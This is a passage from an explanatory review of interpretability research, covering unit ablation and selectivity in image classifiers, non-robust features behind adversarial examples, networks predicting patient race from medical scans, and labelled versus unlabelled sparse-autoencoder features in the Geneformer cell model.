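Morcos and colleagues studied three networks. The first was trained on the MNIST handwritten digits and was fully connected, meaning that every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. The other two were convolutional networks, one with 11 layers trained on CIFAR-10 and one with 50 layers trained on ImageNet. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map of activations. Morcos and colleagues treated each map as one unit.

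The researchers set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the error on test pictures rose. They then computed the rank correlation between the units' selectivity and this rise in error. A correlation of 1 would mean that zeroing the more selective of any two units always raised the error more, and 0 would mean no consistent trend.

On MNIST, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network.

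They had chosen zero as the replacement value after a trial on CIFAR-10 in which they removed more and more units. Replacing the units' activity with its mean did more damage than replacing it with zero, the reverse of what Li and Janson later found for typical components of GPT-2. This may be because many units in image classifiers, like sparse SAE features, are zero on most inputs.

### Averaging over 365 classes

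Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the single-unit ablations and broke the results down by class. One of their networks was a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, which they tested on 200 pictures of each. One unit in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms.

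Every class has the same number of test pictures, so the overall drop is the plain average of the class drops:

overall drop = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₃₆₅) / 365

Youth hostels add 23/365 ≈ 0.06 points to the overall drop in accuracy, and bedrooms add 15/365 ≈ 0.04. Together they account for 76 more mistakes among 73,000 pictures. Even if accuracy on youth hostels fell from 100% to zero, overall accuracy would fall by only 100/365 ≈ 0.27 points. Small gains in other classes make the overall drop smaller still.

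For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points, for waterfalls, after the removal of a unit that responds to them. Removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

Some of these losses could be due to chance, because each is the largest among 365 classes, just as the GraphCast result was the largest of six. Suppose that in each class, removing a unit turned about four correct answers into mistakes and about four mistakes into correct answers. The net change in a class's accuracy would then have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and the worst class would lose around 4 points by chance. A loss of 23 points is far too large for chance to explain.

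As a control with the same built-in bias, Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions in the layer's activations and recorded the loss in the worst-hit class. These losses were smaller than for real units, so the units are more specialised than arbitrary directions.

Selectivity was a useful predictor once damage was measured by class. Removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues also found, but more damage to accuracy on the worst-affected class.

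Small groups of units had much larger effects. For each class, Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. Removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Average accuracy was initially about 50%, so without those ten units the network lost most of its ability to recognise the class. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

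### Ten classes, several layers and spare copies

Averaging over classes is a weaker explanation for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They have only ten classes, so losing one entirely lowers overall accuracy by about ten points, which is easy to notice. But overall accuracy still gives more weight to units that contribute to many classes.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a tiny MNIST classifier with 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by 11.6 percentage points, mostly because the network stopped recognising the digit 1. Removing another lowered it by 44.5 points, because the network misclassified most 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. Removing a unit that helps with only one digit cannot lower overall accuracy by much more than that digit's share of the images, even if the network depends on the unit completely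 to recognise that digit.

Pooling units from different layers can also distort the correlation. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, studied small fully connected networks, using a selectivity measure similar to that of Morcos and colleagues. Units in later layers were generally more selective, but ablating them did less damage. High selectivity did not indicate importance when they ranked the units of all layers together, but it generally did within a single layer, where removing the most selective units first usually did more damage than removing units at random.

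Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The paradox cannot fully explain the CIFAR-10 result, because Morcos and colleagues also computed the correlation layer by layer and still found it negative in the early layers. The pattern within layers was also weak in some of the networks Amjad and colleagues tested, including those trained with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training.

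Redundancy between units can also hide their importance, so Amjad and colleagues removed units in growing groups. Meyes and colleagues found that removing two units together often did more damage than the sum of their separate effects, as one would expect if the units could partly replace each other.

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, compared a unit's effect on its preferred class with its effect on other classes. In one layer of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet, the correlation between selectivity and the ablation effect was −0.43. They then picked out 597 units with above-average selectivity whose removal lowered the network's total error. Removing one of these units typically raised the error for its preferred class and lowered it for the rest.

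The improvement in the other classes is partly a result of how they chose the units. If the total error falls while the error for one class rises, the error for the remaining classes must fall. The harm to the preferred class is more informative because the selection didn't require it. It shows that even units that seem to make the network worse were helping with the class they respond to most.

### Matching units to visual concepts

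Class selectivity compares a unit with the classes that the network has to output, but a unit may respond to something that appears in many classes. Zhou and colleagues therefore also checked each unit against a taxonomy of 1,198 visual concepts. They marked the part of each picture where the unit was strongly active and compared it with the part that showed the concept:

concept alignment = area in both parts / area in at least one part

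The score is 1 if the two areas coincide exactly and 0 if they do not overlap. Each unit gets the label of its best-matching concept. In practice, scores are low, partly because a unit may be active on only part of the object.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used a similar method on VGG-16, a larger scene classifier, and labelled one unit "airplane" with a score of only 0.09. The label still predicts the unit's behaviour quite well, since a simple threshold on the unit's activity distinguished airplanes from other objects in new pictures with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

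A unit's concept scores also helped predict which class its removal would damage most. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starting points and fitted a simple statistical model to make this prediction, using units from three of the copies. On units from the other two, the model predicted the right class out of 365 in 38.67% of cases. Class selectivity was almost as accurate, at 38.08%.

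Bau and colleagues removed groups of the 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. They ranked the units by importance on the training images and measured the damage from removing them on separate images, to avoid picking units that looked important by chance. The four units most important for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Choosing among all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
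|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty units were nearly enough for this network to recognise ski resorts, and without them it did little better than chance at this task. Removing them would have seemed almost harmless if judged only by an overall score.

Bau and colleagues also found that the units that best matched a concept were important to many classes. A snow detector could help with ski resorts, glaciers and igloos. Such a unit is easy to describe, but its class selectivity may be modest because, like the imaginary animal unit, it responds to many classes. When Morcos and Barrett contrasted selective "cat neurons" with "confusing neurons", they left out units that respond to many classes for a clear reason. Morcos and colleagues had warned that they had not measured selectivity for features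 other than classes, so their results might not apply to those features.

Units that were important to only one class, or to none, tended to match concepts less well. This suggests that the units with the poorest descriptions in this layer mattered to fewer classes. In GraphCast, by contrast, removing a feature without a physical label caused global damage. But Bau and colleagues counted the classes for which a unit was among the four most important, so a unit with no good match could still be vital to one class.

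### Training networks without selective units

All of these experiments removed units from finished networks. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, instead changed how much selectivity networks learned in the first place. They added a term to the training objective:

training loss = classification error − α × average class selectivity

With a negative α, training penalises selectivity, so the network learns to classify pictures using less selective units. With a positive α, training rewards selectivity.

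In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity lowered the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network lost no accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of about 2.5, and only about 2 points when it fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity made both networks less accurate, even when the reward was weak.

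A network could avoid the penalty by spreading a selective signal over several units, so that no single unit looked selective. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, though hardly at all in the last two convolutional layers.

Penalising selectivity during training tests something different from ablation. Ablation leaves the rest of the network unchanged, including later layers that learned to use the missing unit. A large effect shows that this particular network depends on the unit, but another network might learn the same task without any such unit. With the penalty, all the weights can adapt during training, so the result shows whether networks of this type need selective units to learn the task well. It does not show what selective units do in a normally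 trained network.

Both answers can therefore be true. A network trained with the penalty might recognise bedrooms without a bed unit, while the ordinary AlexNet still needs its bed unit. Zhou and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained a version of AlexNet with dropout in its last convolutional layer. Dropout switches off random units during training. In this version, removing a single unit did much less damage to the class it affected most, and fewer units matched a concept. The network's overall accuracy was 2% lower.

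In an account of Leavitt and Morcos's work for general readers, Meta AI (2020) argued that if networks without cat neurons recognise cats equally well, researchers should not try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons. This is a good reason not to assume that every classifier must contain cat neurons, but they could still matter in a network that has them. The penalty acts only on class selectivity, so a network with low class selectivity could still contain units for edges, textures or snow. The experiment therefore does not show that networks can do without describable units.

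The outcome also depends on when the penalty applies. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, applied a much stronger penalty to the early and middle layers of a 50-layer ImageNet network. The penalty lowered accuracy if it began at the start of training, but had little effect if it began after the first full pass through the training data. Selectivity in those layers rose sharply early in training and then fell. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that the selective units remaining in the early and middle layers are left over from a stage of training when the network needed them. In the trained network, removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units in random order, except in the last group of layers, where it did more.

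### Testing a unit where its feature occurs

The two sides eventually recommended similar tests. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) proposed testing whether a unit detects curves by removing it and measuring accuracy on pictures that contain curves. They also suggested removing combinations of units that respond to curves, to find out whether the network relies more on single units or on patterns spread across many. They still doubted that single units were the best thing to study.

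The dispute showed that a unit with a negligible effect on overall accuracy may be vital for a few classes. It also showed that a unit with low class selectivity may have a simple description, so the finding that selective units matter no more than others does not mean that undescribed units matter as much as described ones.

Researchers have since used the per-class test on other kinds of network. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) applied it to an audio model that sorts music by genre. Switching off units tied to particular genres had a larger effect than switching off random ones, and doing so improved accuracy for country and pop.

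Later work has also found that how strongly activations affect a network's output can differ from how easily information can be read from them. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied networks that count the objects in a picture. They tested how well a simple classifier could read the count from the activations at different places in the network, and whether swapping those activations between pictures changed the answer. In the middle layers, the activations at the objects' positions strongly influenced the answer, although the count was hard to read from them. In the final layer, the count was easy to read at those positions, but swapping the activations there had no effect on the answer.

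## Image patterns that predict but that people cannot see

Researchers can remove a pattern from the images instead of disabling part of a network, then train a new network on what is left and measure its accuracy. They can do this without seeing or naming the pattern. One study used the method on everyday photographs, in which changes too small for people to notice carry a lot of information about the class. Another used it on x-rays and other scans, from which networks can tell a patient's race although radiologists can't.

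### What retraining measures

Suppose every picture contains two patterns, *a* and *b*, each of which perfectly predicts the correct class. A network trained on these pictures happens to use only *a*. If we remove *a* from the test pictures, this network can only guess. If we remove *a* from both the training and test pictures and train a new network, it learns to use *b* and makes no mistakes.

| Pattern removed | Original network, altered test pictures | New network trained on altered pictures |
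|---|---|---|
| a | Chance | 100% |
| b | 100% | 100% |
| Both | Chance | Chance |

The middle column, like an ablation, shows what one network depends on. The right-hand column shows whether the remaining information is enough for some network to do the task, much as Leavitt and Morcos's penalty showed whether networks could learn without selective units.

Retraining also reduces spoofing, the harm done by the replacement itself. For example, if a black square covers part of each picture throughout training, the network can learn to ignore the square.

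### Patterns that a small change can reverse

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice but that a classifier gets wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these errors happen because classifiers rely on patterns that actually predict the class. Earlier researchers had often treated the errors as flaws in the networks. The paper uses "feature" for any rule that turns a picture into a number, whether or not a network computes it, so this section uses "pattern" to avoid confusion.

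Take two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and scale f so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. A pattern is useful if its average product with the label is positive:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

Now let an attacker add a small change δ to each picture, choosing whichever permitted change hurts most. The pattern is robustly useful if the average is still positive:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

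A useful pattern that fails this second test is non-robust.

For example, suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, and the value of each is 0.02y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel barely helps predict the class. But dividing the sum of all the pixels by 100 gives a feature equal to 2y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time. When the feature is scaled to a variance of 1, its usefulness is 2/√5 ≈ 0.89. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.03 in the wrong direction moves the feature by 3 before scaling, which lowers its usefulness to −1/√5 ≈ −0.45. Each shift is tiny compared with the noise, but the shifts add up across 10,000 pixels. The same attack would hardly affect a large patch that is bright in one class and dark in the other.

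### Training without the non-robust patterns

Ilyas and colleagues first built a version of CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in ten classes, from which they had removed most of the non-robust patterns. They started with a robust classifier, one trained on attacked pictures so that it learns to avoid patterns an attacker can reverse. For each training picture x they recorded g(x), the activations in this classifier's second-to-last layer. They then took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels step by step to produce a new picture x′ that made this distance as small as possible:

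‖g(x′) − g(x)‖

The new picture x′ received the label of x, so the patterns that the robust classifier uses matched the label. Other patterns came from the unrelated picture, so on average they had no relation to the label, provided that the adjustment did not change them.

A new classifier, trained on these pictures without any method for making it robust, had good accuracy on the original test pictures, even under attack. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built another set of pictures using an ordinary classifier in place of the robust one. A classifier trained on the control set also had good accuracy on normal pictures but almost no resistance to attack. Both new classifiers were trained the same way, so the difference must come from the pictures. The results were the same when the new classifiers had a different design from the original ones, so the pictures were not just a coded copy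 of the first network's weights.

### Training on the non-robust patterns alone

The second experiment did the opposite. Ilyas and colleagues took each training picture, chose a wrong class for it, and altered it slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the picture with the wrong class. To a person, the pictures in the resulting training set look normal and their labels look wrong.

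In one version they chose the wrong class at random for each picture. In the other they followed a fixed rule, such as labeling all dogs "frogs" and all frogs "horses". They trained new classifiers on these sets and tested them on unaltered pictures with correct labels. Restricted ImageNet, in the last column, is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
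|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The classifier reached 43.7% even though, under the fixed rule, the visible patterns favour a wrong answer. In the example, the classifier was trained on many frog shapes labelled "horse", and the only pictures labelled "frog" were of dogs with some invisible frog patterns added. When it is given a real frog picture, the shape favours "horse" and the invisible patterns favour "frog", so it can only answer correctly by using the invisible patterns.

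Attacking an existing network shows that changing these patterns changes its output. Retraining shows that the patterns also carry real information about photographs. Ilyas and colleagues add that attacks designed for one network often work on others, presumably because different networks learn similar patterns. Of five network designs, those that learned best from the mislabelled pictures were also the most easily fooled by attacks designed for the original network.

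### The 2019 discussion

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper. In one, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out a problem with the random labels. A visible pattern starts out unrelated to a random label, but the attack may push it slightly towards the new class in every picture, and a new network could learn from this faint but consistent push. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that this can happen and said it was one of the main reasons for the fixed-rule version, in which a small push cannot reverse the visible patterns. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the 63.3%, some of which may come from visible patterns.

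Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some attacks use no predictive pattern at all. Nakkiran trained one target network and ten others for the same task, then searched for small changes that fooled the target while the other ten still gave the right answer. These changes fooled the target about 99% of the time but almost never worked on a freshly trained network. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule and attacks that limited the total size of the change:

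| Attack used to alter the training pictures | Attack also fools a new network | Retrained network gives the true class | Retrained network gives the class shifted by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With the standard attack, the retrained network again did much better than guessing, but with Nakkiran's attack it did worse than guessing because it had learned to recognise the visible animal and give it the shifted label. The target network was sensitive to Nakkiran's changes even though they contained nothing that helps classify real photographs.

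Nakkiran also built a task in which flaws in training alone produce adversarial examples. The task is to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, which a simple rule can do even under strong attack. But one in ten training labels was wrong. Changing each pixel by 0.01 could fool a network that had been trained until it memorised those labels. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data.

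Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful patterns, so fixing flaws in the networks will not get rid of the problem. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this claim and support part of it, since the attacks that failed to transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing. Researchers studying undescribed features therefore cannot treat a network's strong reaction to a small change as evidence that the change affects anything predictive.

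Engstrom and colleagues also claimed in their reply that networks trained under the fixed rule follow the invisible patterns more than the visible ones, but this depends on the attack. With the standard attack in the table, the retrained network gave the true class, following the invisible patterns, in 33.2% of cases and the shifted class, following the visible ones, in 27.3%. When Nakkiran limited the change to each pixel instead of the total change, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%.

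Nakkiran called the definition of non-robust features vacuous, because for every robust pattern one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real pictures. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh gave such a construction, which adds a useless, fragile component to a useful, robust one. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that such mixtures meet the definition but answered that they could not explain the experiment's results. An attack on a mixture would change only the useless component, and a network trained on the altered pictures would fail on real ones. Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was copying the old one, since the old network's responses determined the labels. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the new network learns the patterns the old one used, but argued that such copying could not produce accurate classifiers unless those patterns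 were predictive.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on superposition, the overlap that arises when a network represents more features than a layer has entries. Because of this overlap, small changes to many pixels could add up to a false signal in an unrelated feature. Adversarial examples would then be a by-product of how networks store information. Any such explanation must also account for the networks that learned to recognise real photographs after training on wrongly labelled pictures.

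### Whether people can perceive these patterns

Ilyas and colleagues described non-robust patterns as incomprehensible to humans, but their definition concerns only the size of a change. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people who were shown adversarial images and asked to choose the label a computer would give each one did better than chance on most of the images. This suggests that people can detect some of what the network responds to, at least when they choose from a short list of labels. It doesn't show that anyone would notice the changes in the relabelled training sets, where the altered pictures look almost identical to the originals.

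A pattern may also be invisible in any one picture and still be easy to describe. In the example with 10,000 pixels, nobody could see the pattern, but "the pixels are slightly brighter on average" describes it exactly. Nakkiran mentions a more realistic case, in which an attack that makes a network classify a dog as a plane may turn the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against a blue sky. The tint could easily be too faint to notice, but "slightly bluer" would still describe it.

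Other patterns may be harder to put into words. In their comment on the paper, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer reported networks that learn to classify pictures from fine detail alone, with all the larger shapes removed. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* suggests that people may not see sharply enough to detect such patterns, or may be unable to grasp a pattern spread over the whole image. Better instruments could help with the limits of eyesight, but perhaps not with grasping the whole pattern.

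Ilyas and colleagues concluded that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long as the network relies on non-robust patterns. Their experiments support the narrower claim that networks use predictive patterns people do not notice. The researchers did not test how many of these patterns people could describe using measurements and statistics.

### Race in medical images

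In the second study, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race from their scans alone. The researchers treat race as a social and legal category, not a biological one. Radiologists generally assume that predicting race from scans is almost impossible, and *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* reports that they do no better than chance.

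The study measures accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random patient in a group than to a random patient outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On three large collections of chest x-rays, the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 for Asian, Black and White patients. It stayed between 0.91 and 0.98 when Gichoya and colleagues tested a network on x-rays from a different collection, so the networks were not just relying on quirks of one hospital. Networks also recognised race from chest CT scans (AUC 0.87–0.96), neck x-rays (0.91), hand x-rays (0.87) and mammograms (0.81).

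Medical images contain unexpected signals besides race. Other networks can predict a person's sex, smoking status and blood pressure from a photograph of the retina, as *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) notes.

### Testing the obvious explanations

Gichoya and colleagues first tested whether known differences between groups of patients could explain the result. They trained simple models to predict race from these differences, without the images. Body mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, breast density with age 0.61, and a list of 14 diagnostic labels at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65.

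These tests rule out the recorded variables as a full explanation, but an x-ray contains much more detail than the records. Body mass index is a single number, while an x-ray shows where the fat and muscle are. A yes-or-no disease label doesn't include severity. The networks could therefore be using more detailed versions of the recorded information.

Tests within groups are more informative. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports AUCs of 0.89 to 0.98 for networks trained and tested separately on underweight, normal, overweight and obese patients. The AUC was still 0.91 to 0.95 on chest x-rays in which the radiologist had found nothing wrong.

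When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on data in which all groups had the same distribution of diseases, the AUC fell to 0.75, the largest drop in any test of patient characteristics. This may mean that disease matters more than the other tests suggest. But equalising a dataset this way usually means discarding many images, and a smaller training set could also have lowered the score. Training on a random sample of the same size would distinguish between the two explanations.

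### Removing parts of the x-ray

Banerjee and colleagues then removed various kinds of information from the images. In some tests they trained new networks on the altered images, and in others they used an existing network and altered only the test images. The table gives results for one collection of chest x-rays. The network used in most of these tests had an AUC of about 0.94 on the unaltered images.

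| What the images still contained | Network | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the brightest areas, such as bone | Retrained | 0.96 |
| Detail within one narrow range of sizes | Retrained | 0.75–0.87 |
| Eight of nine squares | Retrained | 0.90–0.91 |
| One of nine squares | Retrained | 0.60–0.88 |
| Everything except the lungs | Existing | 0.85–0.87 |
| Only the lungs | Existing | 0.68–0.74 |

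The second row comes from filtering. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that give the overall shapes to narrow ones that give the fine texture. A filter keeps some of the waves and removes the rest. Banerjee and colleagues trained a new network on each of six non-overlapping ranges of waves, and every network predicted race far better than chance. After one filter removed the broad waves, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the image was an x-ray, but networks trained on such images still predicted race accurately.

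The squares are similarly redundant. Removing any one square made little difference, which rules out a text marker in one corner as the only source of the signal. A single square from the top row was almost enough on its own, with an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88, while the middle square at the bottom gave only 0.60. Different squares and different ranges of detail could still contain different clues, just as patterns a and b could each reveal the class in the example above.

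Tests on existing networks produced larger losses. Blurring the test images lowered the AUC to 0.72 or less. A new network trained on images shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, which removes nearly all fine detail, did better, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.78. The existing network had learned to use detail that the blur destroyed, while training on the shrunken images let the new one learn to use the information that remained. The lung results should be read with the same caution, because an image of lungs on a blank background is unlike anything the network saw in training.

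Clipping the brightest areas may also have left some bone visible, as Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge, so the test does not entirely rule out bone as a source of information about race. Together, the experiments show that this information is widespread and redundant in chest x-rays, but they do not identify what it is.

### Attempts to identify the signal

To find the pattern that lets a network predict race, later studies have mostly looked at how hospitals take the images. A chest x-ray can pass through the body from back to front, which is usual for patients who can stand, or from front to back, which is common with portable machines at the bedside. If racial groups differ in how often they have each kind, a network could use the difference to predict race. Testing on another hospital's images would not reveal this if the groups differ in the same way there.

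*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) looked for visible attributes associated with a network's predictions. A more conspicuous skeleton made the network more likely to predict "Black", while a larger upper lung volume made it less likely. A panel of experts noted that there are no known racial differences in lung volume and suggested that the direction of the x-ray might explain one of the associations. The position of the collarbones was also associated with the predictions, but in the opposite direction from that expected from differences in bone density.

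*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) also traces part of the signal to the settings hospitals use to take the images. In the study, reducing the influence of these settings also reduced underdiagnosis bias, a network's tendency to miss disease more often in some groups. Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in *Not So Black and White* that confounding variables explain the predictions on chest x-rays.

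The newest attempt, *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), automates the search for a description. A language model compares small samples from two sets of x-rays and proposes differences in words, and a second model scores how well each proposal separates the full sets. The system attributed the racial differences to how hospitals had taken the images, not to anatomy. Its answers are uncertain, since its top proposal was correct for only 47% of 57 test pairs with a known difference. It also searches only for differences it can put into words, so it would miss a signal with no short description.

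The information networks use to predict race may differ between kinds of scan. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, networks predicted race very accurately from magnetic resonance images of the heart. Accuracy stayed high after the researchers removed the heart from the images and fell when they cropped the images tightly around it. The networks responded most to areas such as the fat under the skin and to image artefacts. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks given ultrasound videos of the heart predicted race much less accurately than age or sex, and did not generalise well to another hospital. The study concluded that they were inferring race from known confounders.

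Parts of the signal therefore have plausible names. To show that the named differences account for the whole signal, researchers would need to balance or remove them all at once, retrain the network, and find that the AUC falls to about 0.5.

### Information that a network holds but may not use

Most of these networks were trained to predict race, which hospitals don't need. The practical concern is whether networks that detect disease also use race. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, froze its weights, and trained only a new final layer to predict race from its activations. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, so the activations contained much of the information about race even though the original network hadn't been trained to predict it.

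*Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* also reports that a network trained to predict race from mammograms had an AUC of 0.95, while networks first trained to measure breast density reached about 0.80. Including patients of different races in the breast density training data made no substantial difference.

Gichoya and colleagues go further and write that networks "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups. Their own experiments do not show this, because a new final layer can use information that the original one did not. *Drop the shortcuts* provides more direct evidence. It altered images during training and testing to disguise demographic information, which made race harder to detect and the networks' diagnoses fairer. This fits the view that diagnostic networks had been using the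 information, but the alterations may also have changed other information in the images. A more direct test would be to ablate the race information inside a finished diagnostic network, with matched controls, and see which patients' diagnoses change.

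## A cell model: influential features missing from biological databases

Biological databases contain thousands of named concepts describing what genes do, far more than the eight physical variables that Gu and Last used for GraphCast. Even so, about half of the features in Geneformer, a network trained on gene activity in single cells, match nothing in these databases. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed 4,065 features from one layer of Geneformer, one at a time. Of the 20 features whose removal changed the largest number of later features, 8 had no database label.

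Kendiukhov concluded that researchers who study only labelled features may miss the most important parts of a network. The numbers support a weaker claim, that a database label is a poor guide to how widespread a feature's effects are.

### Geneformer and its features

A cell uses only some of its genes at any time. Laboratories can measure how active each gene is in a single cell by counting the RNA molecules copied from that gene. Geneformer receives such a measurement as a list of genes ordered by activity, much as a language model receives a sentence. Its developers trained it on tens of millions of cells to predict some genes in a list from the others. The version Kendiukhov studied has 18 layers and computes 1,152 numbers for every gene in the list at each layer.

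Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained an SAE for each layer using 2,000 cells from K562, a laboratory line of leukaemia cells. Each SAE had 4,608 features, of which 32 could be active at any one gene. Dropping the few features that were never active left an atlas of 82,525, of which 43,241 (52.4%) matched at least one database entry. A second atlas covers scGPT, a similar model that receives measured activity levels instead of a ranking. Only 31.0% of its 24,527 features had a match.

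### How a feature gets a database label

Kendiukhov took the 20 genes at which a feature was most active on average and compared them with gene lists from five databases. Gene Ontology groups genes by biological process, KEGG and Reactome by pathway, STRING by interactions between their proteins, and TRRUST by the regulators that control them.

Some overlap between two gene lists is likely by chance, so a statistical test estimates how surprising the overlap is. Suppose there are N genes in total, K of them belong to a pathway, and k of the feature's 20 genes are among those K. If the 20 genes were a random draw, the probability of an overlap at least this large would be

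p = Σ C(K, i) · C(N − K, 20 − i) / C(N, 20), summed over all i ≥ k

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 20,000 genes and a pathway of 100, we would expect an overlap of 0.1 genes. An overlap of three would have a probability of about 1 in 8,000. That sounds decisive for a single comparison, but each feature is compared with thousands of gene lists, so Kendiukhov applied a correction designed to keep the expected share of false matches below 5%.

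A labelling procedure may also give labels to meaningless features, and the Geneformer atlas has no baseline for how often this happens. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) measured this baseline for a language model they had trained to predict the shapes of proteins. Their procedure labelled 13.7% of the model's SAE features, compared with 1.1% of the features in an untrained dictionary of the same size.

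A match can also describe a feature poorly. One of the most influential features in the later tracing study is labeled "Herpes simplex infection". The label means that the feature's genes overlap with a list of genes involved in that infection, and doesn't imply that the cells had herpes.

To test whether labels predict what features do, Kendiukhov ablated 50 richly labelled features in layer 11 of Geneformer one at a time, setting each to zero in 200 cells and measuring the change in the model's output. For the median feature, the change was 2.36 times as large at genes matching its label as at other genes. The ratio exceeded 10 for 6 features. The labels therefore often indicate which outputs a feature affects, but the test included no unlabelled features. The same test on scGPT gave a median ratio of 0.98, so the labels did not predict the features' effects in that model. Kendiukhov suspects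 this is because the original activity levels were no longer available and the test gave every gene the same level.

### What the databases leave out

Some unlabelled features are easy to describe. When Kendiukhov grouped these features by their top genes, the top genes in a few groups were for ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins, or for assembling parts of mitochondria, which supply its energy. A biologist could name these groups at once, although the automatic test had not labelled their features.

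The choice of list matters even more. In layer 7 of scGPT, only 32.4% of the features matched one of the five databases, but when Kendiukhov tested the same features against a list of 56 cell types, 99.0% were associated with at least one. These associations may be weak, but most of the features are clearly related to something biologists can name.

Databases also have gaps. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) reports that features of a protein model helped identify at least 491 entries missing from a database of protein structures. Biologists study some genes far more than others, so a feature that responds to poorly studied genes is less likely to match a database entry, even if its pattern is clear.

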